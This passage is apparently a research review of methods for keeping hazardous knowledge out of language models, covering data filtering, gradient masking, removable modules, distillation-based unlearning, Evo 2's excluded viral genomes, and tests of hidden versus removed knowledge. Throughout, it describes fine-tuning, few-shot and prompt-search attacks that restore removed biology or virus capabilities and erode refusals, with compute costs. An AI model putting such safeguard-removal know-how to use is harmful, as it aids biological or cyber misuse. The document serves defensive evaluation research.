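Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, because they knew the language of every story and could deliberately withhold labels. They tried to remove Spanish from models with 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, the loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, whereas it fell much more slowly with masking as the share of unlabelled Spanish rose.

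They summarised the difference in a measure called leakage:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training).

Filtering has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns normally from every token that the filter misses. One masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish text, but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. At the largest model size, leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, but smaller models leaked more.

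Cloud and colleagues had suggested a mechanism for this, called absorption. On this account, labelled Spanish trains the reserved weights to predict Spanish. When the model trains on unlabelled Spanish, those weights already contribute much of the prediction, so they take most of the resulting updates. Gradient measurements partly support this. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights, so gradient size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

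Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage in a larger model. Their method gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text, plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict a subject equally well, so a ratio of 1 means the model matched the baseline. When half of the training data had no labels, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, so filtering had removed rather little. The modular model's ratio was 0.60.

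These ratios were measured before any fine-tuning, so they show how much the models had learned but not how long the protection would last. The missing labels may also have been easier to handle than a real classifier's errors. A real classifier might overlook a whole type of document, such as laboratory notes or papers in another language, leaving the reserved weights few labelled examples of that type to learn from. In a blog post about their work, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its labels came from a real classifier and articles on medicine contain plenty of biology.

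If a classifier caught every document in the forget domain, filtering would remove the knowledge just as well as masking, with less harm to the rest of the model.

### The cost to general ability

Shilov and colleagues converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline.

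| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking reduced effective compute on general subjects by about 5% (the paper elsewhere gives 6%). The filtered models improved on those subjects because they trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the removed ones. The masked model was therefore about 14% behind the weakly filtered model in effective compute. In return, it lost more biology knowledge than either filtered model and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. Masking articles about the military instead of biology produced a similar trade-off.

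The 99% figure is the least certain because it implies that a baseline with a hundredth of the compute would predict biology equally well, but the smallest baseline the researchers trained used about a fifty-sixth. Deleting weights can also leave some biology words with almost no probability, which would exaggerate the loss, so the researchers corrected for this in every model before comparing them.

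The masked model's lower general ability could have helped it resist fine-tuning, because a model that is worse at everything might also be slower to learn biology. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general ability was about the same as the masked model's (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). The masked model took about as many steps to reach the baseline as the weakly filtered checkpoint. Lower general ability therefore doesn't seem to explain the masked model's resistance.

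The masked model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, but the two curves then converged. Shilov and colleagues think masking may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially. This could also explain why the masked model took no longer to recover than the strictly filtered one in the main test, even though its biology loss was higher before the attack.

### Several removable modules in one model

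Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), for companies that want to offer different capabilities to different users. For example, a biosecurity laboratory could use a version of the model with virology capabilities while everyone else used a version without them. With filtering, the company would have to pretrain a separate model for each version.

GRAM adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses its shared weights together with the virology module. Training on the paper always updates the module. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, it also updated the shared weights about half the time, chosen at random. The developer can produce a version without virology by deleting the virology module.

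To test whether the models could relearn the removed subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on text about the removed subjects as uncertain as possible, recovered most of what it had lost. A smaller experiment on children's stories, in which the removed subjects were story topics, gave the following compute ratios.

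| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The attack on the 800-million-parameter models used only 1.3% as much text on each subject as the baseline was trained on, compared with 67% in the attack on the masked Wikipedia model. GRAM and filtering could still differ in how well they withstand a longer attack.

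Roland and colleagues also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering on the removed subjects at every size. Larger models recovered less of the missing subject relative to their baselines. However, the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so this trend may largely reflect a relatively weaker attack.

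A simpler approach did about as well when all the labels were present. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and adds each sensitive subject back through a low-rank adapter. The frozen model is an ordinary filtered model, so it has the same weakness when the filter misses something. With half of the labels missing, both this approach and filtering had a compute ratio of 0.85.

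### Training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one

A developer who has already pretrained a model can't go back and apply masking. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a remedy based on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives token *x* probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it *q*(*x*), training minimises

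Σₓ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

which is zero when the two models agree on every token. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

Their first experiment tested whether the removed ability would be hard to restore in an unlearned model that perfectly imitated a filtered one. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model on both English and Korean text. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

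Both students ended up matching the teacher almost exactly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. They found the same pattern in 300-million-parameter models, where the forget domain was multiplication and division and the retain domain included addition and subtraction.

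Distillation compares only outputs. Once the formerly bilingual student gives the right outputs, the loss puts no pressure on it to remove the mechanisms it had used for Korean. The other student had no such mechanisms, and training it to imitate a teacher that couldn't predict Korean put little pressure on it to develop any.

A developer wouldn't normally have a perfectly filtered teacher, since anyone who had one could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned models as teachers. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, while hardly changing its loss on English. Fine-tuning restored Korean quickly in this model, but much more slowly in a fresh student trained to imitate it. In some tests, such students relearned nearly as slowly as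 a filtered model.

The result depends partly on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and it was also worse at addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher's student relearned faster than the other students, though more slowly than the RMU model itself. A teacher whose outputs contain traces of the forbidden knowledge could pass them on to its student.

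This approach needs very few labelled examples because the developer uses them only to unlearn the teacher. They amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The student can then learn from unlabelled text, including text from the forget domain, because the teacher's outputs determine what the student learns.

### Adding noise to save compute

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. If *θ* stands for the teacher's weights and *N* for random weights, the student starts at

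(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *α* sets how much of the teacher to replace and *β* scales the noise. At *α* = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and at *α* = *β* = 1 it is completely random. They then distil the teacher into the damaged student until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. They call the whole procedure UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs).

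More damage made the forbidden knowledge harder to restore but took more compute to repair. On Korean, resistance increased roughly in proportion to the extra compute, and even *α* = 0.2 helped noticeably. On arithmetic, *α* had to reach about 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. The strongest settings matched the resistance of a filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train one. That figure excludes the compute used to pretrain the teacher, so the saving applies to a developer who already has a finished model.

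The attacks were well tuned but short. For the Korean and arithmetic models, Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates over a thousandfold range and reported whichever worked best for the attacker at each point. Five hundred steps on Korean came to about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text the bilingual model had trained on. The experiment therefore shows that distilled and filtered models behave alike early in an attack, but not whether a distilled model would take as long as a filtered one to reach parity.

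The results on a realistic model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with *α* = 0.25 and no added noise, so they only shrank the weights before distilling. This slowed relearning on the biology and cybersecurity tests, but it lowered the average score on the general exam MMLU by 4.9 points, and competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. With *α* = 0.6, the MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

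They suspect that they didn't distil for long enough. They used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number Google used to pretrain Gemma. In the small experiments, repairing a student with *α* = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, that would be 400 billion to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would take the budget of a large developer.

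### Exposure and what it leaves behind

Fine-tuning starts from a model's weights, so text from earlier training can affect an attack only through what it left in those weights. The distillation experiments show that training on a text need not leave anything useful there. Students that began with random weights were trained on the same Korean text as the bilingual model, yet they relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on any. They had been trained to match a teacher's poor predictions of the text, whereas ordinary pretraining would have trained them to predict the text itself.

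GRAM provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its shared weights learned directly from about half of the sensitive text, but the model was still hard to distinguish from a filtered one under a short attack after the modules were deleted. Presumably the modules held most of the specialised knowledge.

However, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly even though its outputs matched a filtered model's. The resistance of filtered models therefore seems to come from the state of their weights. A developer can reach a similar state by other methods, but so far these have been demanding. Masking requires the developer to choose the forget domain before pretraining, and the strongest versions of UNDO repeat most of the pretraining.

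## Toxic text and viral genomes as harder cases

The experiments described so far removed a body of facts or a skill, such as biology, medicine, Korean or arithmetic. Developers also filter out abusive and otherwise harmful text, hoping the model will behave better, and some developers of biological models leave out viral genomes. The evidence that filtering lasts is weaker in both cases.

### Training only on the safest text

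In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then trained every model to follow instructions, using data that included examples of refusals. After this training, the models complied with few harmful requests.

Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on benign data, a collection of school maths problems called GSM8K, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

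| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rephrased versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, and all the improvement came from adding text. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model never learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. Further measures, including tags that marked unsafe text during pretraining, brought the rate down to 8.4%.

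The 5-point rise is modest, and chance variation between training runs could account for some of it. The filter also kept only text rated 0, which removed mildly sensitive material, such as accounts of historical atrocities, along with the worst text. A filter aimed only at the worst text might have had a different effect.

The attack success rate mostly measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, and filtering doesn't specifically train a model to refuse them. The models learned to refuse during later instruction training, and fine-tuning on maths problems eroded those refusals in both filtered and unfiltered models.

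### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity each time the model runs. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the weights so that the model favours preferred answers over rejected ones. The table gives toxicity scores on the Toxigen test, from 0 to 100.

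| Training data | No safeguard | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on some toxic text was more toxic before steering but much easier to correct. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions of ordinary text suffered less (a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.88). Raising the share of toxic text above 10% made steering less effective again.

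Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some features share directions. If **v**ᵢ is the unit vector for feature *i*, they define its entanglement as

max_{*j* ≠ *i*} |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|,

which is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another feature's direction. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, features that appeared rarely were more entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for harmless things, in which case steering away from one disturbs the others.

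This is evidence about how easily a developer can correct a model, but only weak evidence about how long the correction lasts. In Li and colleagues' adversarial test, a program searched for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

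Steering also does little for an open-weight release, because a user can leave it out. Someone who ran the second model without steering would have the version that scored 49.5, which is worse than the clean model with no safeguard. DPO changes the weights, but an attacker can fine-tune them.

### An attack on two of the filtered models

These findings seemed to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' own results on biology, so they attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters and instruction training, but only one had toxic and harmful text filtered out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned each model on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, going through the examples five times in batches of 16, for a total of 1,218 steps. They then gave the models 250 new requests, and another language model graded whether each answer complied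 and how correct and specific it was.

Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average. It also made them substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which give the model examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the attacker's own request. Circuit breaking was effective on these models, although a little fine-tuning had undone it in the biology experiment.

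The two safeguards therefore ranked in roughly the opposite order from biology. However, the results appear as averages in a chart, and a single score based on 250 requests can have a standard error of about 3 points, so a slight advantage for filtering is hard to distinguish from no advantage.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against knowledge but not against propensities. They define knowledge as precise content, such as scientific facts, that a model can learn only from a small subset of its training documents. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, and doesn't require precise information.

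The idea has some intuitive appeal. A model trained without abusive forums still learns from novels and news reports what insults are and how angry people talk. To become abusive, it mainly has to start using that language itself, and a few examples can teach it to. But a model can't learn from general text which of two similar proteins binds to a receptor, so an attacker has to supply that fact.

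This account would also reconcile the two sets of results. If it is correct, Maini and colleagues are right about behaviour when they write that safety "is not about censorship", because a model may need to recognise a harmful request to refuse it reliably. That doesn't imply that the model needs to know how to carry the request out.

However, the experiments behind the distinction differ in almost every other way. The biology models had four times as many parameters and almost no instruction training, and their attackers ran eight times as many steps. Researchers scored one experiment by correct answers and the other mostly by compliance. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different outcomes. The direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves caution against generalizing from it to large models.

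Harmful requests also mix the two categories. Writing an insulting poem takes only willingness, while writing working malware also takes skill. If the 250 requests were mostly of the first kind, filtering had little chance to help. Scoring the requests that require expertise separately would show whether filtering did better on them.

Some results fit neither category. Lee and colleagues' small models were slow to relearn Korean and multiplication, although neither is a set of facts from a few documents. As with biology, the model has a lot to learn in both cases. The useful distinction may be how much new information an attacker has to put into the weights, which is little for compliance and a lot for a language.

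A cleaner test would filter one corpus for both abusive language and a factual subject, then attack the same model separately on each, with equal budgets and an unfiltered baseline for both. The hypothesis would be weaker if the abusive language took as long to restore as the facts, or if precise knowledge that a filter had successfully kept out came back after a few dozen steps. Viral genomes may be an example of such a quick recovery.

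### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genomic language model, trained on DNA instead of text. Given a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of DNA, it predicts the next one. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, Evo 2's training data contained about 9 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life.

Evo 2's developers published its weights, but they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. They kept bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion worked in the sense that Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses poorly.

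Two groups then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the kind of viral sequences that had been excluded from pretraining. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) concluded that data exclusion is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

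| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen viruses (Black and colleagues) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 after fine-tuning on bacteriophages |
| Classifying mutations in an unseen virus (Black and colleagues) | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 for a specialised tool |
| Ranking the effects of mutations (Wei and colleagues) | 0.034 | 0.164 | similar for an unfiltered protein model |

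The second row gives the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random mutation with the property in question above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The third row gives the average rank correlation, ignoring sign, between the model's scores and laboratory measurements. A perfect ranking would give 1.

Wei and colleagues used 28.9 hours on an H100 GPU to get the result in the third row, or about $87 of compute at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. One run of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs nearly the same. Fine-tuning of this size left the filtered biology models below their unfiltered baseline, but it brought Evo 2 roughly level with a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

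That comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because the unfiltered model, ESM 2, learns from proteins instead of DNA and was not very good at the task either. Neither study compared Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so they could not measure the relearning cost C(filtered). They also did not apply unlearning to a genomic model, so they don't show whether filtering withstands more fine-tuning than unlearning does.

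### How much ability came back

The restored scores are low. Because DNA has four letters, a model guessing at random would have a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning lowered Evo 2's perplexity on the unseen viruses from 3.83 to 3.55, which is still only somewhat better than guessing. On the viruses in its fine-tuning data, its perplexity fell to 2.16. The difference suggests that most of what it learned was specific to those viruses.

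Even the small improvement on unseen viruses may not come entirely from knowledge of viruses. Black and colleagues had to shorten the sequences the model could read, which may have damaged it, and fine-tuning on any similar data could repair some of that damage. Their control model, fine-tuned on bacteriophages, improved about a third as much. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, with only 12 unseen genomes in the test.

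The mutation results are clearer, since the control model did no better than chance there. But an AUROC of 0.59 means the model would put the wrong mutation first in 41% of pairs, and the test covered one protein of one virus. The correlation of 0.164 accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the measured ranks (0.164² ≈ 0.03). Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities remain limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

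Both studies mainly tested prediction, although Evo 2 can also generate sequences. Black and colleagues warn that average scores could mislead here, because someone intent on harm can tolerate many failures, and a model that is poor on average might occasionally produce something that works. The New York Times (2026) reported in August on a study, done with an Evo model, that added to worries about AI and biological weapons. Low predictive scores are therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model could not generate anything dangerous.

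### Help from related sequences

Evo 2 may have relearned some things with little fine-tuning because its training data still included much related biology. All cellular life uses nearly the same genetic code as viruses, and the bacteriophages in the data are themselves viruses.

Wei and colleagues found some support for this without any fine-tuning. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. With activations from the original Evo 2, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as high as fine-tuning achieved. They conclude that the model had already encoded relevant knowledge despite the filtering.

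Their own control suggests a smaller effect. When they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, the correlation was about 0.10 (calculated from the 53% advantage they report for Evo 2). The probe could therefore achieve roughly two-thirds of its Evo 2 score without a genomic model, presumably because the laboratory measurements used to fit it also supplied information. Evo 2's knowledge of other organisms may have contributed the remaining third.

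Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity more on viruses closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. When Wei and colleagues tested the model on a species whose close relatives it had just trained on, perplexity fell within 50 steps to the level for harmless DNA from its pretraining data. This took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about $2. When they held out a whole genus, which is a broader group of species, perplexity in one virus family fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the harmless level. In another family, it did not fall significantly even after 2,000 steps.

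The fast recovery may overstate how weak filtering is, because species in the same genus often have very similar genomes, so a model could do well on one by learning the others. Harmless DNA is also an imperfect target, since some kinds of sequence are easier to predict than others regardless of a model's training data.

The slow result is more favourable to filtering. Training Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses helped mostly with their close relatives. If the model had already contained hidden knowledge of the excluded viruses, this training should have brought back the rest, as it does in many unlearned models. The distinction between knowledge and propensity predicts roughly this limited recovery for precise knowledge, so the genome results do not refute it.

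A researcher could find out how much the related sequences helped by pretraining one model without the excluded viruses and another without those viruses or bacteriophages, then comparing how much fine-tuning each needs to relearn the excluded viruses. An unfiltered model of the same size would provide the missing target. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares each fine-tuned model with an unfiltered one of the same size, although it studies proteins and not whole genomes.

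### When the missing data is public

Filtering protects a text model partly because good text for retraining it is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Genomic models get much less of this protection. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that the excluded sequences are often still on the web, where anyone can collect them and fine-tune a model on them.

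GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, though the attacker still needs some technical skill. It describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse, but not block it.

Jaspreet Pannu, one of Black's co-authors, told Axios that developers of genomic models have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. Excluding a broad range of data may mean an attacker has to retrain the model on more of it, but it also makes the model less useful to people designing vaccines.

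## Telling recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge

Suppose fine-tuning on biology papers raises a model's score on a biology test from 25% to 50%. The answers may already have been in the weights, or the model may have learned them from the papers. An attacker may be able to recover existing knowledge without any text on the subject, but needs text that covers the missing facts to teach them to the model.

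We cannot tell from the relearning cost C(*M*) whether a model recovered knowledge or learned it anew. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that a step count has no natural threshold above which we can conclude that the knowledge was gone. Some defences also make fine-tuning slower without removing anything. Deeb and Roger therefore asked which facts come back, instead of how fast they do.

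### Training on some facts and testing others

Their definition of removal uses a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine the year had been 1949, and a developer had trained and unlearned the same model in that world. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is then complete if

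*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two sets. They then fine-tune the model on one set and test it on the other. The fine-tuning text does not contain the tested answers, so a large rise in accuracy must come mostly from knowledge already in the weights. Unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so training that reverses the suppression for one set should tend to reverse it for the other.

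In a toy example with invented numbers, a model knows 90 of 100 unrelated facts, and an experimenter tests each one with a four-option question. Unlearning reduces the model's accuracy to chance. An attacker then fine-tunes it on 20 of the facts until it gets all 20 right.

| | All 100 facts, before attack | 20 trained facts, after | 80 other facts, after | All 100 facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
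| Knowledge hidden | 25 correct | 20 correct | 72 correct | 92 correct |
| Knowledge absent | 25 correct | 20 correct | 20 correct | 40 correct |

If the knowledge was only hidden, and the attack recovers all of it, the model returns to 90% on the other 80 facts. If the knowledge was absent, the model gets about 20 of the 80 right by guessing, give or take 4. Accuracy on the trained facts is the same in both cases. An experimenter who reported only the score on all 100 facts would see the model without the knowledge rise from 25 to 40, even though it had recovered nothing.

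Real results may fall in between. If *s* is the attacked model's score on the untrained facts, *a* the score of a model that knows them and *g* the score of one that never learned them, the recovered share is

*h* = (*s* − *g*) / (*a* − *g*).

With 46 of the 80 correct, *s* is 57.5% and *h* is half. In the toy example *g* is 25%, but in a real experiment the attack may raise it, so both *a* and *g* should be measured on models that have been through the same attack.

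### Checking the 88% figure

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B. They used 628 of each dataset's 785 questions for the attack and the other 157 for testing, then repeated the attack with a different 157 held out. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget domain while lowering it on other text), and training the model on wrong answers. Their main results use unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

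The paper reports that fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of accuracy for all three methods. The abstract describes this as a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula in the paper divides by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. That comparison is fairer because any practice the fine-tuning gives with the test format helps both models.

However, the formula doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Taking *g* as 25%, *h* would be about 83%. Training on wrong answers had also lowered accuracy less than the other methods, so its high recovery is less informative. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. That conclusion held even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on knowledge meant to be retained to 25%.

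Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge by trying it on cases where they knew the answer. They taught a model invented names and birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the weights that stored the birth years stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of the birth years brought it back to 83% on the others. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of fine-tuning.

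When Deeb and Roger used ordinary unlearning on the birthdays, RMU again failed, but recovery was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to the score of the model that never learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught in a short round of fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about studies that unlearn facts about invented authors, such as those by Chen and colleagues and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues.

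An earlier draft reported the opposite result for birthdays, with the attack recovering the forgotten information. A few names in that dataset appeared more than once with different birth years, so the facts were not fully independent. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the authors replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

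A low score on the untrained facts is weaker evidence than a high one. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the forget domain can also restore unlearned knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attack with the same settings but replaced the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models trained with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly regained their biology knowledge. The filtered models' biology scores did not change.

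This result is better evidence of what was in the weights than the attack with papers is. The papers included those that were used to write the test questions, so a model could improve by learning the answers during the attack. Any model that can learn will improve somewhat this way, so the experimenter has to infer from the speed of improvement whether the knowledge was already there. A general encyclopedia offers far less help with specialised virology questions.

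Some Wikipedia articles concern biology, and a circuit-broken model might in principle have learned from them. The filtered models are fairly strong evidence against this. They had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same articles, so their scores should also have risen if WikiText had supplied the answers or improved test-taking in general. The circuit-broken models' gains must therefore have come mostly from their earlier training.

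The filtered models' flat scores are less conclusive by themselves, since fine-tuning on unrelated text might not bring out knowledge that a better attack would reveal. But filtering has no step that suppresses knowledge after the model has learned it. There is therefore no particular reason to expect knowledge from text the filter missed to be hidden, and some of it probably showed in the scores before the attack.

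RMU has failed in a similar way. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain domain, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples could hardly contain the answers to more than 1,200 questions, so the model probably recovered knowledge it already had. A company could undo this safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

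### Gains without the missing knowledge

Both tests assume that the attack doesn't raise scores in some other way, but it can. Feng and colleagues found that Phi-1.5 did better on questions about some invented authors after training on others. The model was released before anyone invented these authors, so it could not have been recalling facts about them. In the toy example, such an effect might let a model with no knowledge of the remaining 80 facts answer 28 of them correctly instead of 20. An experimenter who still set *g* at 25% would wrongly conclude that some knowledge had come back.

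Even false text can raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers to contain misinformation, hoping that filtered models trained on the result would resist relearning better. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests instead. The researchers suspect that text with a biological flavour made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. (The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place.)

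Rosati and colleagues' attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models shows how large the resulting error can be. After the attack, Strong Filter scored 45.3% and the baseline scored 60.0%. With *g* set to 25%, these scores give *h* = 20.3 / 35, or 58%, even though most of the relevant text had been filtered out of Strong Filter's training data. Much of the 45.3% predates the attack, since Strong Filter had already scored 39.9% on the full test. A sensible *g* for this attack is therefore about 45%, and an unlearned model would have to score well above that to provide evidence of hidden knowledge.

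Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models, once fine-tuned, regained the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they answered by choosing a letter. The models recovered less when scored by the probability they gave to each answer's wording, as in a cloze test, particularly after unlearning with negative preference optimisation. Recovery that appears only with letters may partly reflect skill at the multiple-choice format rather than knowledge of the subject.

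Feng and colleagues recommend that experimenters state and limit how much information an attack could inject. They applied this to an attack that searches for a 100-token prompt to restore WMDP-Bio answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prompt can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Recording one answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so recording 55% of 1,300 answers would take about 1,430 bits. By this estimate, the prompt could hold all the answers it elicited.

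Capacity shows only how much information an attack could add, though. Łucki and colleagues fitted the prompt to fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the others. Similarly, weights can absorb far more information than a prompt, but fine-tuning can add only the information in its training text.

### Related facts and shared wording

Facts within a science are rarely independent. A model that learns how insulin acts can rule out wrong answers about diabetes without having read about them. Deeb and Roger therefore discarded overlapping questions, which left 785 of the 3,260 in the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They say most of the discarded questions could have been kept without harm, but a looser filter would have risked letting duplicates through.

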